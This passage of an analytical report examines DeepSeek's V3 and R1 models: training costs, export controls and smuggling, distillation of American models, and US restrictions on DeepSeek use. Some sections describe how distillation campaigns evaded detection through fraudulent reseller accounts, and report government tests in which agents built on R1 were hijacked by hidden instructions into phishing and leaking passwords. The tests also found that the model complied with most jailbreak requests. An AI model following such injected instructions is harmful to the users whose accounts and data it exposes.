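A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models of a year earlier. He concluded that V3's cost was in line with the trend at best, and probably higher.

Amodei would not give an exact cost for Sonnet, but the range he indicated allows a rough comparison with the trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, a smaller drop than the trend predicts. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 cost a ninth as much, a slightly larger drop than predicted.

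The weakest part of the argument is the factor of four, which Amodei called a guess. His team's published 2020 estimate was 1.68 a year. With that number, the expected saving is only about 3.4 (1.68 × 2), and V3 would be ahead of the trend even if Sonnet had cost $20 million. Amodei had good reasons for the higher number, since progress had probably sped up and the older estimate covered algorithms but not hardware. But he also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was writing to defend export controls.

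*Anthropic CEO*, a reply posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected to Amodei's comparison. Amodei had described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, and added that Sonnet remained much better at real-world programming. According to the reply, the Sonnet that excelled at programming was a later version, released in October 2024. V3 came out two months later, which leaves little time for costs to fall.

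DeepSeek tested the October version of Sonnet. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that Sonnet beat V3 at fixing bugs in real software, 50.8% to 42.0%, and on graduate-level science questions, 65.0% to 59.1%. V3 was well ahead on the MATH-500 problems, 90.2% to 78.3%. So Amodei was right about programming, but a single factor of two is a crude summary of models with such different strengths.

Whichever version of Sonnet is used for comparison, the final run was probably four to ten times cheaper, far less than the factor of several hundred that people got by dividing an American company's budget by $5.6 million. Pilz and colleagues had called this kind of saving the access effect, in which a given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce each year. Amodei expected the reduction, but he thought it was new and geopolitically important that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate it.

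Amodei also put the cost of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips at around $1 billion and concluded that its total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies. That conclusion depends on the chip count, which he said he could not confirm, and it looks doubtful for OpenAI at least. SemiAnalysis's two figures, $1.6 billion and $944 million, together come to about $640 million a year over four years. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, nearly eight times as much, on computing for research and development alone.

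### The $294,000 for R1

In September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement contains the first cost DeepSeek gave for the stages that turned V3 into R1, again at $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
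| Creating the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The supplement gives the number of chips as "64*8", or 512, a quarter of V3's cluster. R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80. The chip-hours in the table confirm the number of chips, because 512 chips running for 198 hours is 101,376 chip-hours, and for 80 hours is 40,960. With 64 chips, the two runs would have totaled less than 18,000 chip-hours.

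A Reuters report that CTV News carried gave the right number of chips but said R1 had trained for 80 hours in all, which would have cost only about $82,000. The report left out the 198 hours for R1-Zero, which account for more than two-thirds of the total.

The supplement does not make clear whether the 41,000 hours include the stages in which the model learned to imitate written examples, but those stages would add little to the total. Three passes through the 800,000 examples come to about 13 billion tokens. At the speed of V3's pre-training, that would take some 2,300 chip-hours and cost less than $5,000.

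The important omissions are the cost of V3 itself and the cost of the research. The table does not count DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, or the work of the people who helped write and check training examples.

Some news coverage again treated a partial figure as the whole. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* gave $294,000 as the cost of training the model and described it as little more than pocket change. Reuters reported the number alongside a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about models like V3, whose training the $294,000 excludes. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, correctly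 added the roughly $6 million for the base model. By DeepSeek's figures, the chip time for both comes to $5.87 million.

In January, Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek didn't disclose how much computing R1 required because the amount would reveal more chips than the company wanted to admit. They expected that creating the training examples had been especially demanding. DeepSeek's new figures are very different. The company reports using 512 chips, and only 5,000 hours to create the examples. No outsider has audited these figures, but they are at least compatible with other researchers' findings. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Nature that attempts to replicate the method elsewhere had shown that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance.

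### Why Epoch AI had guessed $1 million

In January, Epoch AI estimated that R1's reasoning stages cost about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. Two large errors in the estimate partly cancelled out, which brought it closer to DeepSeek's figure.

Epoch estimated the operations used to train R1-Zero by multiplying the number of training steps by the questions per step, the answers per question, the tokens per answer and the operations per token. It had to guess the batch size, and its guess was 128 times too high, so the estimate came to nearly a fifth of the operations in V3's pre-training. That pre-training cost $5.3 million, and Epoch assumed that the chips would work as efficiently for R1-Zero, which put the cost at about $1 million. A second round of reinforcement learning might have doubled this, but the batch size might also have been smaller, so Epoch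 kept $1 million as its total estimate.

Corrected for the batch size and the larger number of steps, Epoch's method puts the cost of R1-Zero at about $10,000, while DeepSeek reported $202,000. If the answers were as long as Epoch assumed, the chips did about a twentieth as much useful arithmetic per hour as in pre-training, or roughly 1% of their peak. The share would be a few percent if the answers were longer.

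Low efficiency is normal in reinforcement learning. Much of the time goes to generating answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and a few very long answers can delay the rest. DeepSeek's system also had to move models in and out of the chips' memory between generating answers, scoring them and adjusting the weights. Epoch had considered an efficiency of about 5% but thought it unrealistically low.

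Training R1-Zero took about 0.2% as many operations as V3's pre-training, but almost 4% as many chip-hours. The more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less closely a threshold in FLOP will match one in dollars. This matters for laws that use both compute and cost to identify developers.

### Which figure shows who can build such a model

The figures in the dispute cover very different things:

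| Figure | Given by | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Chip time for V3's final run | R1's reasoning stages, research, staff, buying chips |
| $294,000 | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Chip time for R1-Zero, the training examples and R1 | V3, earlier experiments, staff, buying chips |
| About $1 million | Epoch AI, January 2025 | An estimate of the same stages as the $294,000 | The same items |
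| Over $500 million | Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | A minimum for DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history | Staff, running costs |
| About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | Servers for all the chips shared with High-Flyer | Staff, running costs |
| $944 million | Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | Operating those servers | Staff, buying the servers |

A newcomer with $5.87 million could not have built R1 from scratch. It would first have had to work out what to build, and for that the cost of research and access to chips matter much more than the cost of the final run. Salaries alone would have exceeded that budget. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that its junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even if everyone earned a junior salary, the payroll would be $15 million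 to $30 million a year.

Other companies' spending gives an idea of how much computing the research takes. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that total at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public in January 2026. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its $5.87 million of final runs would be part of a total of $26 million to $61 million. This range is rough because it rests on only three companies, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without a family of video models whose cost is very uncertain.

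The $1.6 billion is more than a newcomer would need to spend, since it also covered trading and serving customers, and a newcomer can rent chips instead of buying them. A company starting without DeepSeek's methods would more likely have needed between several tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. Many large firms could afford that, but fewer could also assemble the researchers and obtain thousands of advanced chips, so R1 weakened the claim that only a few companies can build frontier models by less than the headlines implied.

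However, the small figure may be the relevant one for a legal threshold based on spending. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a training cost threshold of $100 million, 17 times the cost of the chip time for V3 and R1 together. R1's final runs would have been far below that threshold no matter how much DeepSeek had spent on earlier research.

Copying R1 costs far less than developing it, because DeepSeek published both the method and V3's weights. Someone who starts from those weights can repeat the reasoning stages with 512 chips in about 12 days, renting them for roughly $294,000. Training a smaller model on R1's outputs is cheaper still. Amodei thought several companies with a good base model could produce a reasoning model because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected their number to shrink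 once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the rival kept improving its models. Followers have also had to pay for their own research. MiniMax and Z.ai could study everything that DeepSeek and the American companies had published, but they still spent several times as much on experiments and other development as on their final training runs.

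## Whether DeepSeek depended on American chips and American models

Even if many companies can train frontier models, a government keeps some control over those companies as long as they need something only the leaders can supply. DeepSeek may have needed two such inputs. It trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts, and OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of American models.

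### Which chips DeepSeek could buy

The United States barred sales of Nvidia's H100 chip to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still buy the H800 until October 2023, when the United States barred those sales too. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits, and it was still legal to sell to China when R1 came out. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis of American AI policy, gives these dates.

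| Chip | US rule on sales to China | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Barred from October 2022 | SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had some |
| H800 | Allowed until October 2023 | DeepSeek reports using it for V3 and R1 |
| H20 | Allowed in January 2025 | SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had some |
| Blackwell | Barred | A US official said DeepSeek trained a later model on it |
| H200 | Allowed with conditions from December 2025 | Nvidia had sold none in China by late February 2026 |

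A Chinese company could legally buy H800s before October 2023 and keep using them afterward, since the ban applied to new sales. This is the most likely explanation for the 2,048 H800s in V3's cluster, but DeepSeek has not published its purchase dates. Any H100s would be much harder to explain, but DeepSeek has not confirmed owning them.

Nvidia also helped DeepSeek get more out of the H800s. In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), described Nvidia's internal records. According to the records, an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" produced large gains in training efficiency. Moolenaar argued that this help had undermined the export controls, but he acknowledged that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary commercial partner.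 The records also include DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for V3. This mildly supports the figure, though Nvidia may have copied it from DeepSeek.

### Did R1 show that the controls had failed?

One reading of R1 was that the export controls had failed. They were based on the idea that a frontier developer needs huge numbers of the best chips, but DeepSeek had come close to o1 with a small cluster of second-best ones. The opposite reading was that DeepSeek had depended on advanced American chips, which it bought before the rules tightened. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) took this view and concluded that DeepSeek had used "gaps and lags" in the controls to get its hardware.

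The second reading fits the evidence better. The 2022 rule did fail in one respect, because it allowed sales of the H800, which turned out to be good enough. But R1 is weak evidence about whether the stricter 2023 rule works, because chips last for years and a company with a stockpile can train several models before a ban on new sales limits it. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek acknowledged that limited access to chips was holding it back. Rhodium also expected better-supplied rivals to adopt DeepSeek's methods and train larger models with them.

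The University of Virginia's summary adds that the restrictions encouraged DeepSeek to find savings that richer companies had neglected. This is plausible but hard to test, since DeepSeek's budget gave it reason to economize anyway.

American officials expected the controls to have more effect once companies outside China moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. Rhodium Group thought Blackwell would dominate AI computing outside China by 2026. That shift would have been a clearer test of the controls than R1, but reports soon emerged that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips too.

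### What is known about smuggling

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips reportedly first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After the chips passed an inspection by server companies, smugglers reportedly dismantled the installations and shipped the chips to China. Nvidia called the story "far-fetched" but promised to look into credible tips, according to Alleyne's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’* (2025).

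Two months later, a senior Trump administration official went further, saying in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

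People almost certainly smuggle Nvidia chips into China, since American prosecutors have brought several cases. In November 2026 the Select Committee published a further report alleging sophisticated smuggling networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). The case against DeepSeek in particular is weaker because it rests mainly on anonymous sources and an official who kept the evidence secret, and the two accounts may not be independent.

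Blackwell chips also can't explain R1. The first servers containing them reached American data centres only in late 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 that December after training it for almost two months. If the later claims are true, they suggest that DeepSeek still needed American chips in 2025, because a company would be unlikely to take that risk for hardware it could get an equivalent for in China.

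### Chinese-made chips

The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, but according to Rhodium Group it can make fairly advanced chips by using older machines and more steps. This method has a high defect rate. The Financial Times reported that the usable share of Ascend chips rose from 20% to 40% in about a year. Ascend chips also relied on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. The United States restricted this memory in December 2024, but news of the plan had come out six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile.

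Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Chinese chips became good at running models first. In June 2026 Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported the same week that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's V4, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. This was a partial exception, but still far from training a frontier model from scratch, since post-training took only about 5% of the chip time for R1.

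DeepSeek seems to be preparing for that step:

- In September 2026 it was reportedly ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) put the value at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip.
- Later that month it released programming tools for Ascend chips that it had developed with Huawei, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reported.
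- It was also helping to design future Ascend chips, according to two people quoted in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.
- In November a Chinese newspaper reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed the story, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gave the date as 2027.

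American policymakers disagree about how to respond to Huawei's progress. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling American chips to China gives Chinese companies less reason to develop their own. Saif Khan, a former White House official, replied that any reliance on smuggled Blackwells shows how few good chips China makes, and that the H200 would be "a lifeline". President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, on conditions that included a certificate that no military user would get the chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not sold any two months later.

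Chip controls therefore still gave the United States some hold over DeepSeek in 2026, but a successful V5 run on Ascend chips would remove much of it.

### How distillation through a paid interface works

The second input, the outputs of American models, is much easier to get. AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. A competitor can send many thousands of prompts, keep the best answers and train its own model to reproduce them. It can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

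Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot copy a whole model (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A developer still needs a base model and the chips to train it.

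A single prompt of this kind looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning fully. Such a request becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Companies that want to avoid notice buy access from resellers, who spread the prompts over many accounts and mix them with those of ordinary customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, points out that no single stream of queries then looks like extraction. Stricter checks would catch more extraction, but Toner warned that they would also block legitimate customers.

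Investigators can instead look for traces in the finished model. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a method called SCOUT that needs only the model's answers. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts short sequences of these, which makes a profile of each possible teacher's style. It then gives a suspect model *S* a score for each possible teacher *T*:

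*Z*(*S*, *T*) = average over prompts of [*d*(*S*, *T*) − *m*(*T*)] / *s*(*T*)

Here *d* is the distance between the suspect's answer and the teacher's profile, *m* is the average distance of the other candidates' answers to the same prompt, and *s* measures how much those distances vary. A very low score means the suspect is closer to that teacher than unrelated models usually are.

Jang and colleagues tested this on 12 public models that other developers had built from two of DeepSeek's small distilled versions of R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of prompts, while an earlier method identified nine on mathematics prompts and only one on conversation. So the traces can survive substantial later training. But if SCOUT finds no match, that means only that no candidate stands out, and the model may still have learned from one of them earlier. A match between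 R1 and an OpenAI model would also be hard to interpret, because ordinary web pages contain so much text from ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI said within days of R1's release that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used output from OpenAI's models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), a paper on tracing distillation, cites an Axios report of the allegation from 29 January 2025.

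DeepSeek answered in September, when Nature published the peer-reviewed paper. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek had told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds that V3's pre-training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

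This denial covers pre-training and reasoning examples, but not the roughly 200,000 examples of other tasks used in R1's later training, which were partly reused from V3's post-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek had not fully explained where the data for turning V3 into R1 came from. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check where it came from.

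Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall, the referee from Hugging Face, agreed that DeepSeek probably had not needed OpenAI's outputs, but could not be completely sure.

Others remain convinced that DeepSeek copied American models. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited DeepSeek's paper, which he said described using external data to improve R1. The paper is weak evidence for this, because it says that the reasoning examples came from R1-Zero and an early version of R1, and that V3 rewrote some of them.

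### How much of R1's performance distillation could explain

R1-Zero is the best evidence on whether DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from American models. It reached nearly R1's full AIME score by learning from automatic checks of its final answers. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, the model wrote all the reasoning itself in this stage, so it had no other model's reasoning to copy. The later stages, whatever data they used, added only about two percentage points to the score.

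DeepSeek may have gained more from American models before the reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning depends on a base model that already guesses fairly well, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, stressed in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek had found this in early experiments, when two much smaller models barely improved on AIME. V3, the base model for R1, may have gained some of that ability from AI-written answers on the web.

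That contribution was probably modest in mathematics. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, solved fewer of the AIME problems than R1-Zero did at the start of its training. GPT-4o's answers could have taught V3 useful facts and solution methods, but not the long, self-correcting reasoning that made R1 strong.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that the base model had picked up o1's reasoning from the web. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before the first version of o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version, and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without any examples from o1. The experiment cannot show how much V3 depended on older OpenAI models,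 whose answers may also have been in Alibaba's data.

Distillation probably accounts for little of R1's gain over V3 in mathematics and programming. It could have mattered more for general requests, where R1 improved most over R1-Zero and where DeepSeek has explained its data less fully. It is unknown how much of V3's own ability came from American models.

### The evidence from 2026

The evidence that DeepSeek later distilled American models is much stronger. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, and that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's account of the memo. Eleven days later Anthropic published figures for three Chinese companies that had used Claude without permission:

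| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

The three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked each campaign to a company through internet addresses and other technical data, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. DeepSeek showed Claude finished answers and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led to them, which produced worked examples that a reasoning model can learn from. It also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and rewrite politically sensitive questions so that Chinese censors would accept them.

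Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has long supported export controls, but its account is specific, and OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. Its account does not show that DeepSeek copied Claude to build R1, because Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign. DeepSeek was also responsible for less than 1% of the exchanges. But 150,000 good examples could be valuable, since DeepSeek needed only a few thousand for the first stage of turning V3 into R1, and 800,000 to train its small distilled models.

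Anthropic also argued that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation. That may be true of some later models, but it doesn't fit R1-Zero well. Anthropic's further claim that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips is only partly convincing. Training on written examples takes little chip time, so chip controls hinder a company far more in building a strong base model and running reinforcement learning than in learning from copied answers.

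In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and said federal investigations had confirmed the use of proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Toner had been more cautious in April, when she said the evidence of distillation was strong but distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies kept up. She added that public information did not show how much it helped. Her view is closer to the published evidence, because a count of exchanges shows that companies copied but not how much their models improved as a result.

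American companies have had trouble cutting off this input. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, yet it recorded 16 million exchanges. When it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Better detection can make copying slower and more expensive, but developers can also learn from strong models with published weights, such as R1, whose licence allows it.

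## How the United States restricted the use of DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026

From January 2025, U.S. governors, members of Congress and federal agencies responded to R1 mainly by issuing or proposing restrictions on the use of DeepSeek. These rules bind buyers and users in the United States, and none would require DeepSeek to test a model, report on it or publish a safety plan.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Status in December 2026 |
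|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, New York and Virginia bans (early 2025) | State employees, and in Virginia also contractors and users of state networks | DeepSeek on state devices or networks | Apparently still in force |
| Senator Hawley's bill (January 2025) | All Americans and American companies | AI trade, research and investment with China | Apparently not enacted |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (February 2025) | Federal agencies | DeepSeek's app and services | Apparently not enacted |
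| No Adversarial AI Act (June 2025) | Federal agencies | AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Apparently not enacted |
| Intelligence provision (December 2025) | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek on national security systems | Law |
| Homeland Security order (July 2026) | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek products, and other companies' products built with them | In force |

### Bans on government devices

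Texas was the first state to restrict DeepSeek. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, Governor Greg Abbott banned it and several other Chinese apps from state-issued devices. New York and Virginia followed within two weeks.

Virginia's executive order went furthest. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), it bars state employees from using DeepSeek on state devices and contractors from using it on equipment the state owns or leases. It also bars anyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks, including visitors on their own phones. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that also covered other Chinese models. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers that February.

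Members of both parties introduced the federal version, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, in the House in February 2025. The Senate text, set out in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, or a company High-Flyer owns. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write rules for removing them from agencies' systems. This wording clearly covers the phone app and DeepSeek's website. It less clearly covers a copy of R1 on an American cloud company's servers, because High-Flyer doesn't provide that service.

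The bill does not seem to have become law. Johnson (2026) reported in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that federal agencies, including the Commerce Department, used their own discretion to block DeepSeek. A government-wide statute would have required them to do so. In December 2025, Congress did pass a narrower provision aimed at DeepSeek's use on intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

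### Broader proposals in Congress

On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill that would forbid Americans to import AI technology from China or export it there, do AI research with Chinese institutions, or invest in Chinese AI companies. Downloading a Chinese model's weights could count as importing technology, so critics warned that someone who downloaded R1 might face up to 20 years in prison, the maximum under the export law from which the bill took its penalties.

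Hawley's bill was the only measure that would have restricted what private citizens do on their own computers. A government would have to go that far to stop people from using published weights, and it would also need a way to find out who had them. Congress appears not to have passed the bill. In November 2026 two House committees described in detail how three American companies used Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the committees' report it reviewed, that any of the three had broken a law.

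The House Select Committee on the CCP published its first report on the company, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in April 2025. It said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company and altered answers to suit the Communist Party. It also said that DeepSeek ran on restricted Nvidia chips and had probably copied American models. The report recommended tighter export controls but did not itself restrict anything. The charge about data applies only to people who use DeepSeek's own service, but any copy of the model could give altered answers.

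In June 2025 the committee's leaders from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, with a matching Senate bill. It would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials who review risky suppliers, to keep a public list of AI from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get off the list by showing that it was free of a foreign adversary's control, but not by showing that its model was safe, so the bill gives a Chinese developer no reason to test more carefully. Congress seems not to have enacted this bill either, since in November 2026 the committees were still recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal systems.

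### The government's evaluation of September 2025

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (the original R1, a May update of R1 and the newer V3.1) on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

| Subject | Main result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cybersecurity | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best |
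| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents using the updated R1 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | The updated R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests, and the American models with 8% |
| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading ones |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |

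An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account. An attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The jailbreak result is consistent with DeepSeek's own tests, in which R1 gave unsafe answers far more often without the filter on the company's servers. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its 94% figure applies to the bare model, not to DeepSeek's hosted service. The gap between 94% and 8% is probably due in part to how the companies release their models, since most of the American ones come with their makers' protections. The cost result is less useful because it depends on which American model is used for comparison, and because a company that runs the weights on its own chips does not pay DeepSeek's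 prices.

CAISI could do all this without DeepSeek's help because the weights were public. In that respect, a foreign developer that publishes its weights is easier to examine than one that doesn't. But people had been downloading the original R1 for eight months by the time the results came out, and DeepSeek had no duty to fix anything CAISI found. The developer obligations that researchers proposed in 2023 would have required such tests before the release, when the company could still decide against it.

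### The Homeland Security order

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the first rule to cover all federal civilian agencies. Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order lists a release date of 24 July 2026 on its cover, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

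Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which the No Adversarial AI Act would have put in charge of its list. A budget official chairs the council, and GovInfo's text of the 2021 regulation lists members from the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security, among others. The council examines a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

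The government had rarely used this power. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the Director of National Intelligence published the first order under it in September 2025, against the software company Acronis.

The DeepSeek order requires agencies to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchasing, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek products already on their systems or ask for an exception. Bot Mutiny and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) report that the order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

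That phrase seems to cover an assistant that runs an altered copy of V3. It might not cover a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's outputs, because such a model contains none of DeepSeek's weights. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, raised this problem with Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. If the order covers Nemotron, agencies would have to remove a product of the largest American chip company. If it does not, a supplier can distill DeepSeek's models into a new one that does much of what they do.

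The order exempts national security systems and systems for "sensitive compartmented information", the most closely guarded intelligence. The Defense Department and the intelligence director are largely responsible for these systems. Other agencies have 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception if removal would harm an essential function or the national interest. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, decides whether to grant it. The notice does not specify how to count the 60 days, but if they began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

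Private citizens and businesses can still use DeepSeek. Under the government's 2020 rule, published on GovInfo, such orders do not bind non-federal organizations, except federal contractors and subcontractors to which an order applies. A company with both government and private customers may therefore have to keep DeepSeek out of its government work but can use it in the rest of its business.

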